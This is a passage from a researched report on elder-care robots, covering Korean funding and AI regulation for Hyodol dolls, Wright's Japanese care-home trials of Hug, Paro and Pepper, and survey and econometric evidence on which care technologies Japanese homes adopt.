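Government funding for a Hyodol programme usually runs out after two years. Repairs and network service then stop, and Shin and Jeon found that many recipients are too poor to pay for either. Managers can look for donations or another grant, leave the doll in the home without its network connection and updates, or take it back.

The owner probably loses more by the second choice now than when Shin and Jeon did their fieldwork. The doll could then speak only from scripts, so a disconnected one could presumably still greet its owner and ask for a hug. A doll that depends on ChatGPT needs a connection to hold a conversation. Without one, the owner might keep a familiar object that no longer answers her properly, and her caregiver would no longer receive its alerts.

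Many programmes still depend on temporary schemes. Cheongju obtained its 100 Chorongi dolls through a government trial of innovative products, and the rural county of Danyang is distributing 200 under a "smart village" project (Jang, 2026, *단양군, AI 돌봄로봇으로 어르신 돌봄 안전망 넓힌다*). According to Kim Yong-hoon, 81 local governments were running their own care-robot schemes in March 2026, many of them built around cheap smart speakers. Some of these governments did not know whether people were using the devices, or had no arrangements for maintaining or recovering them afterwards.

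The research service wants national rules on who buys a device, who pays its running costs, and who retrieves it or passes it on when a project ends. It also wants budgets to cover installation, network charges, repairs and training as well as the purchase. In October 2026 the government promised to invest about 400 billion won in AI for welfare and care over five years, directly and indirectly. But under its draft budget, funding for a separate programme that supports technology for older people would fall from 1.52 billion won in 2026 to 1 billion in 2027.

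Long-term care insurance could provide steadier funding. The National Health Insurance Service, which runs the scheme, has already listed fall alarms and conversational devices for emotional support as equipment the insurance can cover. Progress has been slow, according to Edaily's *유예 없이 높인 인증 문턱…돌봄로봇 보급 난항* (2026). The service tightened its certification standards, and manufacturers complain that it gave them too little time to adapt.

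Insurance would also not cover many of the people who have dolls now. It covers only people certified as needing care, whereas the state programme that employs the home-visit caregivers mainly serves people without that certification. A lonely widow who can still cook and wash would probably still depend on her city's budget for a doll.

### Korean rules on AI and personal data in 2026

The Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general privacy law, normally requires separate consent for sensitive data, including data on health and beliefs. Hyodol's registration questions touch on both, since the caregiver asks about medicine and about church or temple. Since 2024 the law has given people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to an explanation. These rights probably don't apply when a depression flag leads only to a phone call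 from a welfare worker, because a person decides what happens next.

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that it covers companies that develop AI and companies that build another firm's AI into their own products. A doll maker that uses ChatGPT appears to belong to the second group. Such a company must tell users in advance that its product runs on AI and must label generative AI output, though there are exceptions where AI use is already obvious.

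The notice can appear in a contract, in a manual or on a screen. It does little for an owner with poor sight or dementia unless somebody reads it to her and repeats it. The duty to disclose also does not stop a doll from saying that it loves her, so it answers only part of the objection that the dolls deceive their owners. Companies are unsure how to comply. By late September the science ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency, according to Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

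Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI. Another lawyer, Lee Keun-woo (2026), describes the test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. The system must operate in a listed area, such as the provision of health care, medical devices or public bodies' decisions about public services. Its consequences must also be serious, judged by how many people it affects, what happens when it fails and how much a human really decides. A doll that sings and gives reminders would probably not qualify, but a model that effectively decided who saw a psychiatrist might, especially if staff simply followed its flags.

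The company must judge this itself before offering the product, and can ask the ministry to confirm its judgement. If the system counts as high-impact, the company needs a risk-management plan, a way to explain the main criteria behind results, measures to protect users, and a published contact for the person who supervises it. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year, but the duties already apply.

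Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 add support for groups vulnerable in their use of AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that a bill introduced the same day would require public institutions to review security and control access before they use AI. The bill could affect welfare offices that hold years of records about people's sleep and moods.

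It remains unclear who is responsible when a care robot causes harm. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports criticism that the AI Basic Act lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is liable when an AI system causes an accident and for compensating victims. If a doll failed to report a fall, the maker, the welfare centre and the company supplying the language model could blame one another. The National Assembly Research Service has asked for rules on liability for malfunctions and on consent to the use of personal data, and for a guaranteed alternative for people who do not want care from an AI device.

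## Three robots in one Japanese care home

In the best-documented mismatch between care robots and a Japanese care home, the home tried three robots and kept none of them. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at the home, which he calls Sakura, in Kanagawa prefecture next to Tokyo. He observed it before the robots came, during six-week trials of Hug, Paro and Pepper, and after the robots left. He titled his 2023 book about the research *Robots Won't Save Japan* in response to two earlier Japanese books, both called "Robots Will Save Japan".

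Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, according to *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics* (Hundt, 2024). The trials at Sakura took place around 2017, and some of what he saw is now out of date. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, and a robot connected to a language model can hold conversations that Sakura's Pepper could not. Physical care has changed less. In Asia Times (2026), Giulia De Togni, a health researcher at the University of Edinburgh, describes a Tokyo laboratory where engineers had a humanoid lift a mannequin from a bed hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. People remotely controlled some of the robots she observed, either partly or entirely.

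### The home and the engineers

Sakura is a publicly funded care home of the most common type in Japan. Wright counted 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care staff. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. In a later interview he gave lower figures, about 60 residents and 25 staff, perhaps because he left out short-stay residents and part-time workers.

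Before going to Sakura, Wright spent three months at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which ran the government's main project to develop care robots. Its engineers helped private companies plan and test their machines. They treated care as a series of separate tasks, such as moving someone or speaking to them, and looked for a machine to do each one. Wright calls this "algorithmic care". In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, he says he knew of only one time in those three months when the engineers visited a care home and met the people who were supposed to use the robots.

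Some engineers were unhappy with this. Marshall (2023), in a review of James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan*, quotes one who doubted that robots were a practical solution at all. Hundt cites interviews in which Japanese roboticists said they had wanted to work with older people but their organisations would not give them the resources.

### Hug and the work of lifting

Hug had the strongest practical case of the three. Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand, from bed to wheelchair, wheelchair to toilet and back again. Marshall reports that each resident who needed lifting was lifted eight times a day. Allison (2024), in a review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, mentions 400 lifts a day, which is plausibly the total for the whole home, since it would mean about 50 residents needed lifting. Marshall gives the share of staff with back pain as 86% and Allison gives 58%, possibly because they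 are counting different degrees of pain. At either rate, a manufacturer would expect staff to welcome a lifting machine.

Hug is heavy and boxy. A caregiver positions the resident over its arm, presses a button to raise them, wheels the machine to a bed, chair or toilet, and presses another button to lower them.

The staff disliked the machine almost at once. They thought it looked frightening and expected residents to hate it. When they tried it, a couple of residents found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine, but the staff took the complaints as a reason to stop. They told Wright they wanted to care with their own hands. In a conversation with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright recalls one of them saying that using the machine meant moving older people "like a piece of luggage".

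Caregivers at Sakura joked and gossiped with residents while lifting them, and Wright argues that this contact gave both sides *anshin*, or peace of mind. A resident who trusts the person holding her is less afraid of falling. The engineers had planned to remove the strain of lifting, but the staff believed that the machine would also take away this trust. There is little evidence that residents agreed, because the objections Wright reports came mostly from staff.

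The machine was also awkward to use. Staff could not leave it in a corridor or bedroom, where a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake, so they had to fetch it, position it and put it away for each lift. It was too big for some rooms and hallways, and Hundt adds that it did not account for differences between people's bodies.

Wright describes caring with one's own hands as an ideal in Japan, which could explain Hug's failure. The staff didn't use slings or other simple lifting aids much either, so they were not objecting only to robots. But training and rules may matter as much as national ideals. British care workers presumably value touch too, yet hoists are routine in Britain, where regulations since 1992 have required employers to avoid risky manual lifting where they reasonably can. Trying a ceiling hoist, which needs no fetching or storing, would have helped to tell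 the two explanations apart. If staff had refused that as well, the cultural explanation would be much more convincing.

### Why Paro is a seal

Paro weighs about as much as a small baby and has soft artificial fur over a mechanical body. It responds to touch, sound and light by moving its head and tail, blinking and crying, and it stays at about body temperature. It can learn to respond to a name if someone calls it by that name for long enough. Its cries are recordings of Canadian harp seals, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018).

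Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata of AIST, has said he chose a baby seal because few people have held one, so they have little to compare the robot with and are readier to accept what it does. He had also worked on a robot cat, but people who knew cats found it disappointing compared with real ones.

This is nearly the opposite of the thinking behind Hyodol. Kim Ji-hee gave her doll a role, a voice and songs that older Koreans would recognise, whereas Shibata picked an animal that almost nobody has memories of. Paro doesn't speak or follow social customs, so it needs very little adaptation to work in another country. That may be one reason Denmark, not Japan, was the first country to make it part of dementia care, as the anthropologist Shawn Bender says in CaMP Anthropology's *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines* (2025).

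At Sakura, Paro was popular for the first few days. Staff thought it was cute and expected it to be the least demanding of the three robots, since they could just put it in front of someone. Then one man found the zip under its body and kept trying to take its skin off. Staff thought this was dangerous, so they moved the robot to a table he couldn't reach.

A woman whom Wright calls Ito, who had dementia and was fond of animals, became deeply attached to Paro. At first she talked to it alongside the other people at her table. Later she put it on her lap, wheeled herself back to her room, put it to bed and talked to it there, often crying. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her.

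Some staff thought Paro was very good for Ito because it stimulated her. Others felt uneasy watching her and worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw from people. The home concluded that staff should limit and supervise the time residents spent with Paro, and staff often put it out of reach. Wright notes that studies of people with advanced dementia elsewhere have found similar reactions to Paro. In one case, a nursing home had to reorganise its routines so that caregivers could watch users more closely.

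### A different reading of Ito's attachment

Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, largely agrees with Wright's criticism of the industry but thinks Paro may have served Ito better than the staff or Wright thought. Almost all the residents of such homes are disabled people, and Hundt argues that the book describes what they did without considering how it might have seemed to them. The book therefore gives the staff's interpretations of Ito's behaviour in place of her own.

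Hundt offers several other interpretations. A care home's dining room is noisy and bright, and many people with dementia find it exhausting to filter out lights and background sound, so going to a quiet room with something soft to stroke is a sensible response. Some residents may be autistic without having been diagnosed, and an intense interest, repetitive touch and time alone can help them stay calm. Paro might also have given Ito an acceptable excuse to leave without explaining herself. If so, staff who took the robot away and urged her to socialise removed something that helped her and added to her distress.

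Hundt does not claim to know that this was true of Ito, and says the argument about autism might not apply to any resident in the book. Hundt identifies a gap in the evidence but does not fill it. Wright saw Ito cry, and tears can express grief, comfort or both. Ito's refusal to eat without Paro is worrying if she was losing weight, but letting her have the robot at the table would easily solve this.

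Sakura had only one Paro, on trial, for all its residents, and the staff could not easily solve this problem. When one woman took the robot to bed, nobody else could use it. This may explain some of the rationing better than any theory about dementia, and it would have been a problem even if everyone had agreed that Paro was helping Ito. Hundt also accepts that benefits for some users do not settle whether a home should buy a Paro, given its price, the risk of infection and the extra work for staff.

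The disagreement has a practical consequence for research. Someone could have recorded Ito's sleep, meals and signs of distress on days with and without Paro, and asked her what she wanted in whatever way she could answer. Hundt's principle, "Nothing About Us Without Us", comes from the disability movement and applies to ethnographers who study robots as well as to the engineers who build them.

### Pepper and the caregiver who copied it

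At Sakura, staff wheeled Pepper to the front of a large room, where it introduced an exercise session, played music and demonstrated arm and upper-body movements for seated residents to follow. One of its programs adapted a routine by Yamazaki Ritsuko, the head of a leisure research centre. The French company Aldebaran had designed Pepper for the Japanese market, and its owner, SoftBank, advertised it as a robot that could read people's emotions from their faces. Wright says that commercial users almost never used this feature because it took so much work to set up.

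At Sakura, Pepper could not hold a room's attention alone, although the makers had assumed that a machine at the front could. Pepper is short, so people at the back could not see its movements, and many residents had trouble hearing its high-pitched Japanese. Many also had dementia, and staff had to explain every day what Pepper was. Residents were interested in it but mostly did not do the exercises until a caregiver stood beside it, copied its movements and repeated its words.

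The staff enjoyed having Pepper, and it looked more like their idea of a robot than the other two did. But it needed a wireless connection, which the home barely had, and it sometimes broke down. Other homes had trouble with Pepper too. In 2018, when about 500 Japanese care homes were using it, a SoftBank manager acknowledged that some workers found it hard to set up and wanted it to respond to voice commands and move around by itself.

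The home's manager did try to make Pepper more local. He was keen for it to sing the national anthem or songs from the area, because singing was a large part of life at Sakura, with frequent karaoke, weekly music therapy and a visiting chorus. The trial model did not let him choose the songs. The robot spoke Japanese and came from a Japanese company, yet the people who knew what these residents liked to sing had no way to tell it. (The CARESSES project, by contrast, gave Pepper software about its users' cultures.)

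### The robots themselves needed care

After the trials, the manager decided that none of the robots had saved enough staff time to be worth keeping. According to Allison, some residents had not minded the robots or had liked them, especially Paro. But staff resisted them, feeling that the machines got in the way of the personal touch they were supposed to provide. When the staff learned how much the robots cost, they asked why the money could not be spent on their wages.

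Wright's best-known finding is that "the care robots themselves required care", as he wrote in MIT Technology Review (quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective*). Staff had to move, clean and start up the machines, explain them to residents, supervise their use and store them afterwards. The engineers did not always think of these jobs as work. Hyodol dolls also made work for Korean caregivers, though most of those Shin and Jeon met still thought the dolls were worth having. At Sakura, staff were with the residents all day, so a companion robot had much less to offer there than it would for someone alone at home.

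Wright did not time the extra work. His claim that even a few minutes lost each hour mattered to staff already running between call bells is plausible, but it is an impression. A six-week trial also probably overstates the burden, because people are slowest with a new machine at first. But Wright also interviewed people from robot companies, and managers and staff at several homes that had bought care robots, and found that most residents and staff stopped using the machines within a few months. If the work had become easy with practice, more of those homes would presumably have kept using the robots.

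Sakura was not hostile to technology. It already kept its records on iPads, and it later bought robotic vacuum cleaners. Staff were happy to hand over hoovering and mopping because they did not see these chores as a way of getting to know residents. They therefore divided work between people and robots differently from the engineers, who had started with lifting, comforting and conversation. De Togni's more recent interviews suggest that this division may vary, since some Japanese care workers and family carers welcomed help with lifting.

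### Robots and migrant caregivers

Wright thinks Japan could end up using both care robots and foreign workers, although Japanese politicians have often presented the robots as an alternative to them. The robots at Sakura took over some of the talking and touching, which he considers the skilled part of the job, and left staff with pushing, cleaning and supervising. A caregiver who had led the exercises herself, watching faces and chatting, now stood next to Pepper and copied its movements.

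Employers and roboticists often doubt that foreign workers can do the skilled part of the work. Many Japanese people told Wright that foreign caregivers could not be fully accepted because they do not know the traditional songs. But a worker who speaks little Japanese can wheel in a robot that gives instructions in fluent Japanese and plays the right music. The robot would supply the local culture, and the home could hire almost anyone to operate it. Wright says robots could in this way make care "culturally odorless", a phrase the media scholar Koichi Iwabuchi used for Japanese exports that carry no obvious trace of Japan.

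Wright expects the workers to be worse off as a result. The robots are expensive and the insurance system has limited money, so a home that bought many of them would have to save elsewhere. He thinks the most likely result is larger homes with lower-paid and less skilled staff, many of them migrants whom employers could easily exploit. He presents this as a possible future and had not seen it happen. There were still few foreign caregivers when he did his fieldwork. Marshall notes that 213 foreign nationals passed the exam to become a certified care worker in 2017, compared with 65,000 Japanese, although caregivers can work without the certificate.

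Wright's account of Pepper is the main reason to doubt the scenario. Residents followed the robot only when a person repeated its words, and someone had to explain to them each day what it was. Those jobs require good Japanese, so a worker without it would be least able to help when the robot failed. Current language models weaken this objection, because a robot that can answer residents' questions and translate for a caregiver needs less help than Pepper did. They would make the arrangement more workable, but they would also make Wright's worry about pay and skill more serious.

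Since then, the government has opened more routes for migrant workers, with targets in the hundreds of thousands, so part of his prediction has come true. Vogt and Koenig point out that many homes also combine several responses to the labour shortage. This shows that robots and migrants are not alternatives, but it doesn't show that homes use robots to speak Japanese in the migrants' place.

Wright's observations count against the idea that older people's attitudes force this choice on Japan. The Japanese caregivers and residents at Sakura were much less worried about foreign workers than the engineers were, and he warns against assuming that older Japanese people are xenophobic. Marshall adds that the debate leaves out Japanese married women, many of whom work part-time in care because tax rules discourage them from earning more. He doubts that slightly higher wages would change this unless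 the tax rules also change.

### Paro in France and Canada

A French trial suggests that caregivers produce some of the effects people credit to a robot or to a culture's fondness for robots. The sociologist Martin Chevallier observed a two-week trial of Paro in a public care home near Paris, which ended just before the lockdown of March 2020. He had already spent two weeks on the dementia ward getting to know its residents and routines. Medical Xpress' *Exploring the potential of the seal-like Paro robot* (2022) describes his findings.

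Putting Paro in front of residents or on their laps was often not enough to get a response. Some ignored it, and others were afraid it would bite. When a caregiver called Benoît tried to place it on the lap of a woman Chevallier calls Ms Quesada, she nervously told him to take it away. He then held it against his own chest and invited her to stroke it, and she did.

Another resident, Mr Rey, asked what the robot was called but could not catch the answer. Maria, a caregiver who knew about his life, suggested the name of a dog he once had. He drew Paro closer and hugged it, repeating the name tenderly.

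In a few seconds, Maria had connected a machine to something its user already loved. Kim Ji-hee spent years of interviews trying to do the same for a whole generation of Koreans. Maria needed to know only about Mr Rey, not about French attitudes to robots. Shibata's choice of an unfamiliar animal may have made this easier, because people have few existing associations with seals and can give one a dog's name.

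If this trial had taken place in Japan, an observer could easily have described Mr Rey's hug as evidence that Japanese people see a spirit in objects. Researchers therefore need to know how much help the users had before they credit culture for a robot's success. A fair comparison between France and Japan would give both groups the same robot and the same amount of time with caregivers who knew them equally well. Neither Wright nor Chevallier could make this comparison, since each watched a short trial in a single home.

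The failures need the same caution, because staff in a Canadian care home raised several of the same worries as staff at Sakura. *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026) describes group sessions held twice a week for four weeks with ten residents who had dementia. The researchers then showed short video clips of the sessions to ten members of staff. Residents smiled at Paro, kissed it and held it, and staff were pleased. But these responses depended on someone placing the robot within reach and encouraging residents, and the researchers did much of that themselves.

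The Canadian staff wanted something that would free up their time. They feared that residents would try to feed Paro, found it heavy for frail people in wheelchairs, and doubted that the ward would keep using it if it needed constant supervision. One also said that residents liked ordinary soft toys just as much, and the home already had dolls and robotic cats that worked well. That is one person's impression, but Wright's study does not establish whether Ito would have been as attached to a toy seal.

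French designers have also misjudged what care homes need. Tamaki-Welply (2026) studied Kompai, a wheeled French robot with handles, meant to help residents practise walking. Its makers tested it extensively in care homes, but a designer who worked with them said they had chosen its functions without really discussing them with users. The designer said the robot did not address the small difficulties of everyday life, "so it's not used at all".

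## Which devices Japanese care homes adopted

Sakura kept none of its three robots, but most Japanese care homes have adopted some of the devices that the government promotes as care technology, mainly sensors. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of residential facilities use a bed sensor every day, while 9.1% use a transfer aid such as Hug. Both figures come from the Care Work Foundation's annual survey of Japanese care employers, which covered 8,955 establishments as of 1 October 2025 and was published in July 2026. Across all types of care service, only 1.0% used a conversational robot every day.

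Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare ran its own survey between September and November 2025 and received 6,875 replies, a response rate of 35%. The table covers the six kinds of device most like robots. The first column of figures shows the share of residential and overnight services that had introduced each device, and the second shows the share of all owners, including day centres and home-visit services, that had stopped using it.

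| Device | Introduced it | Owners no longer using it | Average price per unit | Subsidy ceiling per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | ¥254,000 | ¥300,000 |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | ¥3,318,000 | ¥1,000,000 |
| Transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% | ¥570,000 | ¥1,000,000 |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% | ¥518,000 | ¥300,000 |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | ¥394,000 | ¥300,000 |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% | ¥418,000 | ¥300,000 |

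The two surveys rank the devices in the same order but give different figures. For transfer aids, most of the gap disappears after accounting for disuse. About 80% of owners still used their transfer aids, and about 82% of services using transfer or mobility aids did so almost daily. Applying those rates to the ministry's 15.8% leaves about 10% using them almost daily, close to the foundation's 9.1%. For sensors, the ministry's figure is lower than the foundation's, probably because its residential group includes many small dementia group homes and short-stay services, which buy less technology than large nursing homes.

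Sakura was typical in having no lifting machine, robot seal or humanoid. Its experience of giving up such machines may be less typical, because four in five surveyed services that owned a transfer aid were still using it. Wright's interviews at other homes suggested much more abandonment. The survey probably understates it, since a home that returned a device after a trial, as Sakura did, would presumably answer that it had never introduced one.

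### The priority list, the subsidies and the fee rules

The health and economy ministries keep a joint list of the technologies they want developed and sold, which they drew up in 2012 and revised in 2014, 2017 and 2024. According to the ministries' press release, the 2024 revision, which has applied since fiscal 2025, changed "robot technology" to "care technology" in the list's name. It also added equipment for rehabilitation exercises, for meals and nutrition, and for dementia care, bringing the list to nine areas and sixteen kinds of device. A product generally has to fit the list to qualify for a subsidy. Record-keeping software qualifies, so a home can count as a user of care technology even if it has no robots.

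According to health ministry slides from June 2026, prefectures pay at least three-quarters of a device's price if the care home meets certain conditions, such as setting up a committee on safety and workload, and at least half if it does not. The subsidy is capped at ¥1 million for a transfer or bathing device and ¥300,000 for most others.

Transfer aids have a higher subsidy ceiling than monitoring devices, but at average prices the subsidy covers three-quarters of the cost of either. This comes to about ¥428,000 for a transfer aid and ¥190,000 for a monitoring device, both below their ceilings, and leaves the home to pay about ¥143,000 and ¥63,000 respectively. The newest funding, a separate ¥22 billion programme in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, covers four-fifths of the cost and concentrates on monitoring devices, record software and staff intercoms, because the ministry considers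 their time savings proven.

Long-term care insurance also pays homes extra for using sensors. Since fiscal 2024, a home can claim a monthly supplement for each resident if it has a committee on safety and workload, reports its results and uses at least one of three technologies: monitoring devices, intercoms or record software. The basic supplement is 10 units, at about ¥10 a unit. A home can claim 100 units if it uses all three, divides work among its staff appropriately and shows that its results have improved. A home with 80 residents would therefore receive about ¥8,000 a month at the basic rate or ¥80,000 at the higher one. Lifting machines do not count towards either supplement.

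In August 2025, 31.9% of special nursing homes, the most common type of publicly funded home, claimed the lower supplement and 2.8% the higher one. Of the services claiming the lower supplement, 61.6% said they would struggle to provide monitoring for every resident. The cost explains why, since eighty sensors at the median price of ¥150,000 come to ¥12 million. Even if a subsidy paid four-fifths of that, the home would need nearly three years of the extra ¥72,000 a month from the higher supplement to recover its share, not counting intercoms and software.

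A third incentive relaxes the staffing rules. Homes must normally employ at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024, certain private homes may employ 0.9 for every three if they use several technologies and can show that care and working conditions have not suffered. The rule has had little effect so far, and the ministry's data on overtime and leave include only eight such homes. Homes of this type already average one worker for every 2.6 residents, so a lower minimum saves most of them nothing. The fee rules may soon change. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported that the ministry presented proposals for the fiscal 2027 revision in late November 2026.

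### Using subsidies to estimate what robots do to staffing

In 2017, Japanese nursing homes with a robot were more likely than others to have a human resources manager (68% compared with 58%) and to be trying to improve wages to keep staff (59% compared with 45%). If the homes with robots also have more workers, good management may be the reason, rather than the robots.

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on 857 nursing homes from the Care Work Foundation's 2017 survey. Prefectures that offered subsidies that year typically paid half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000. Each prefecture decided annually how many robots to support. Some planned to support none, and one planned to support more than one per nursing home. Homes in generous prefectures were more likely to have a robot, regardless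 of how well they were run.

The researchers used these plans as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a home gets a robot but doesn't affect its staffing in any other way. Suppose the share of homes with robots is 10 percentage points higher in prefectures with generous subsidies than in others, and homes there employ 2.8% more care workers on average. If the subsidies affect staffing only through robots, the whole difference must come from the additional homes with robots, so a robot raises the number of care workers in a home by 2.8% ÷ 0.10 = 28%.

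Eggleston and colleagues estimate that homes with robots had 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. All of the additional staff were non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report difficulty keeping staff, a problem that about a third of all homes reported. A plain comparison of homes with and without robots gives much smaller differences, with 3% to 8% more staff and almost no difference in retention. The researchers suggest that homes struggling to recruit are more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a plain comparison.

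The method assumes that the subsidies are connected with staffing only through robot adoption. But a prefecture that promotes robots might also try harder to recruit care workers. Eggleston and colleagues checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they adjusted for other subsidies for securing workers. Dividing by the difference in adoption still magnifies any error. In the example, an unrelated 1% difference in staffing between prefectures would add 10 percentage points to the estimated effect of a robot.

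Eggleston and colleagues say that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12 per home. Their estimate is on a logarithmic scale, and converting it exactly gives nearly three times as many (e^1.06 ≈ 2.9). Even a doubling is surprisingly large, because the robots in most of these homes were bed monitors.

Having more employees does not necessarily mean providing more care, because the survey counted employees rather than the hours they worked. Revenue did not grow significantly faster in homes with robots, so it is hard to see how they could have paid for a quarter more full-time staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that some homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers, which would leave the hours of care unchanged. The retention result is more convincing evidence that robots eased the shortage, though the study found no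 significant fall in actual turnover.

The claim that robots did not reduce the quality of care is weaker still. It appears in the headline of *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works. The study did not measure residents' health or experience. Its conclusion about quality is an inference from the finding that homes with robots had more nurses and fewer problems keeping staff.

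Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, three of the four researchers, have more direct evidence from a separate survey that followed homes between 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025) found that homes using robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores that people develop from lying in one position. This study did not use subsidies to separate the effect of robots from existing differences between homes, so better-run homes may have both bought more robots and taken better care of residents' skin.

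The 2026 article is the published version of a paper that had circulated for five years, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The earlier version, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, a result that is not among the 2026 article's main findings. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* suggests that wages may have fallen because sensors reduced the work of night shifts or because more nurses moved to part-time work.

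### The economists and the anthropologist studied different robots

In 2017, 26% of nursing homes had at least one robot. More than half of these had monitoring devices (14.9% of all homes), while only 7.7% of all homes had transfer aids and 2.8% had communication robots. None of the three robots that Wright watched at Sakura was a monitoring device. This difference in the machines studied explains much of the apparent contradiction between Eggleston and colleagues' findings and Wright's account of robots that made extra work for staff.

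The subsidies probably weighted the estimate further towards sensors. A ceiling of ¥100,000 covers half the price of a ¥200,000 device, but less than a fifth of the average price of a transfer aid in the ministry's 2025 survey. Homes that bought a robot in 2017 because of a subsidy were therefore more likely to choose something cheap. The estimated staffing effect comes mainly from those homes, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a subsidy led a home to buy a Hug or a Pepper. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also found that the link between robots and staffing was strongest for monitoring devices.

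Whether a bed sensor is a robot depends on the definition. Eggleston and colleagues cite the economy ministry's definition, under which a robot senses information, makes a decision and takes physical action. A sensor under a mattress does the first and arguably the second, but it only sends an alert, and a person takes any physical action. Japanese policy counts it as a robot anyway, though the new name adopted in 2024 is a much better description of the devices that homes were buying.

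Wright feared that robots would leave care homes with lower-paid and less secure staff. The economic results support him on this point, as Eggleston and colleagues found growth only in non-regular jobs. They did not find support for his expectation that robots would bring in migrant workers. Homes with robots employed more foreigners, but the estimated effect based on subsidies was close to zero, which suggests that homes that adopt robots also tend to hire foreigners.

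### Why sensors spread and lifts did not

Cost is a likely reason that some services have no care technology. Of these services, 67.9% said that the purchase cost was a burden and 48.8% mentioned running costs. Special nursing homes had an average margin of only 0.7% in fiscal 2025, and 49.1% made a loss, according to 日本時事新聞's *デイサービスの収支差率、6.2％から1.4％に低下 介護全体は4.3％ 厚労省の経営実態調査* (2026).

Price does not explain why homes prefer sensors to lifts. One lift can serve many residents, while each sensor monitors one bed, so equipping a whole home with sensors costs far more than buying a lift or two. Bathing devices are even stronger evidence that price is not the reason. They cost nearly six times as much as transfer aids, and the subsidy ceiling covers less than a third of their average price, but more homes have them than have transfer aids, and very few owners have stopped using them. Some managers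 may have counted the mechanical bathtubs that most nursing homes already had in 2017, which would inflate the adoption figure for bathing devices.

Time savings are a better explanation, though official measurements found them for both sensors and transfer aids. In trials at 38 homes, monitoring devices saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes on direct care and rounds. A transfer aid saved nine minutes each time a resident went to the toilet, because one caregiver could do the work of two. The aid saves no time where caregivers already lift residents alone.

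Sensors also let homes cut back on night rounds. Of 2,705 services using monitoring devices, 40.4% had replaced fixed night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 35.8% made rounds less often. Only 3.3% had cut the number of staff on duty at night. Residents may benefit too, since staff open their doors less often while they sleep, although the survey didn't ask them.

Space could explain why bathing machines succeed and lifts fail. A mechanical bath stays in the bathroom and a sensor stays under the mattress, so staff don't have to fetch and store them, as they did with Hug at Sakura. Among services without care technology, 30.0% expected trouble with placing, preparing and maintaining it. The figures fit this explanation, but no survey compares homes with wide and narrow corridors, or mobile lifts with ceiling hoists.

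The surveys provide the least information about norms of touch, which Sakura's staff gave as a reason for rejecting Hug. Only 8.0% of services without care technology mentioned reluctance to use it. That is weak evidence against Wright, because the question covered all technology, including software, and managers probably answered more often than the people who do the lifting. In a small group of 126 services using transfer or mobility aids, 49.2% said that frontline staff had proposed buying them, compared with 33.9% for sensors. Some Japanese caregivers clearly want lifting machines, but this figure covers only services that went on to use the aids. The ministry could learn much more by asking care workers at the 169 services that had stopped using their transfer aids why they stopped.

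Sensors were already about twice as common as transfer aids in 2017, seven years before the fee supplements began, so the supplements cannot explain how sensors got ahead. The supplements may have widened that lead. The share of residential services with monitoring devices rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in 2025.

None of these explanations requires the sensor to suit Japanese culture, and a care home in another country could use the same sensor. Communication devices, for which language and manner matter most, are among the least common devices in Japanese care homes and among the most often abandoned.

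### Humanoids in late 2026

Humanoids are still at the trial stage in Japanese care. At a large care-equipment fair in Tokyo in October 2026, Enactic showed a robot called Ena folding a T-shirt, putting it in a bag and closing the zip while an employee controlled it remotely, the Korean newspaper Financial News reported. The company is still developing Ena and is teaching it cleaning and laundry, which it describes as work that care staff don't need to do themselves. At Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya, a wheeled humanoid called D1 has carried dishes on a tray in a trial, according to *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026).

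These jobs are closer than Pepper's to the vacuuming that Sakura's staff gladly gave up, but a humanoid may be too expensive for such work. A robot that needs a remote operator moves the labour elsewhere, though it might still help if one operator could serve several homes or work at night from another time zone.

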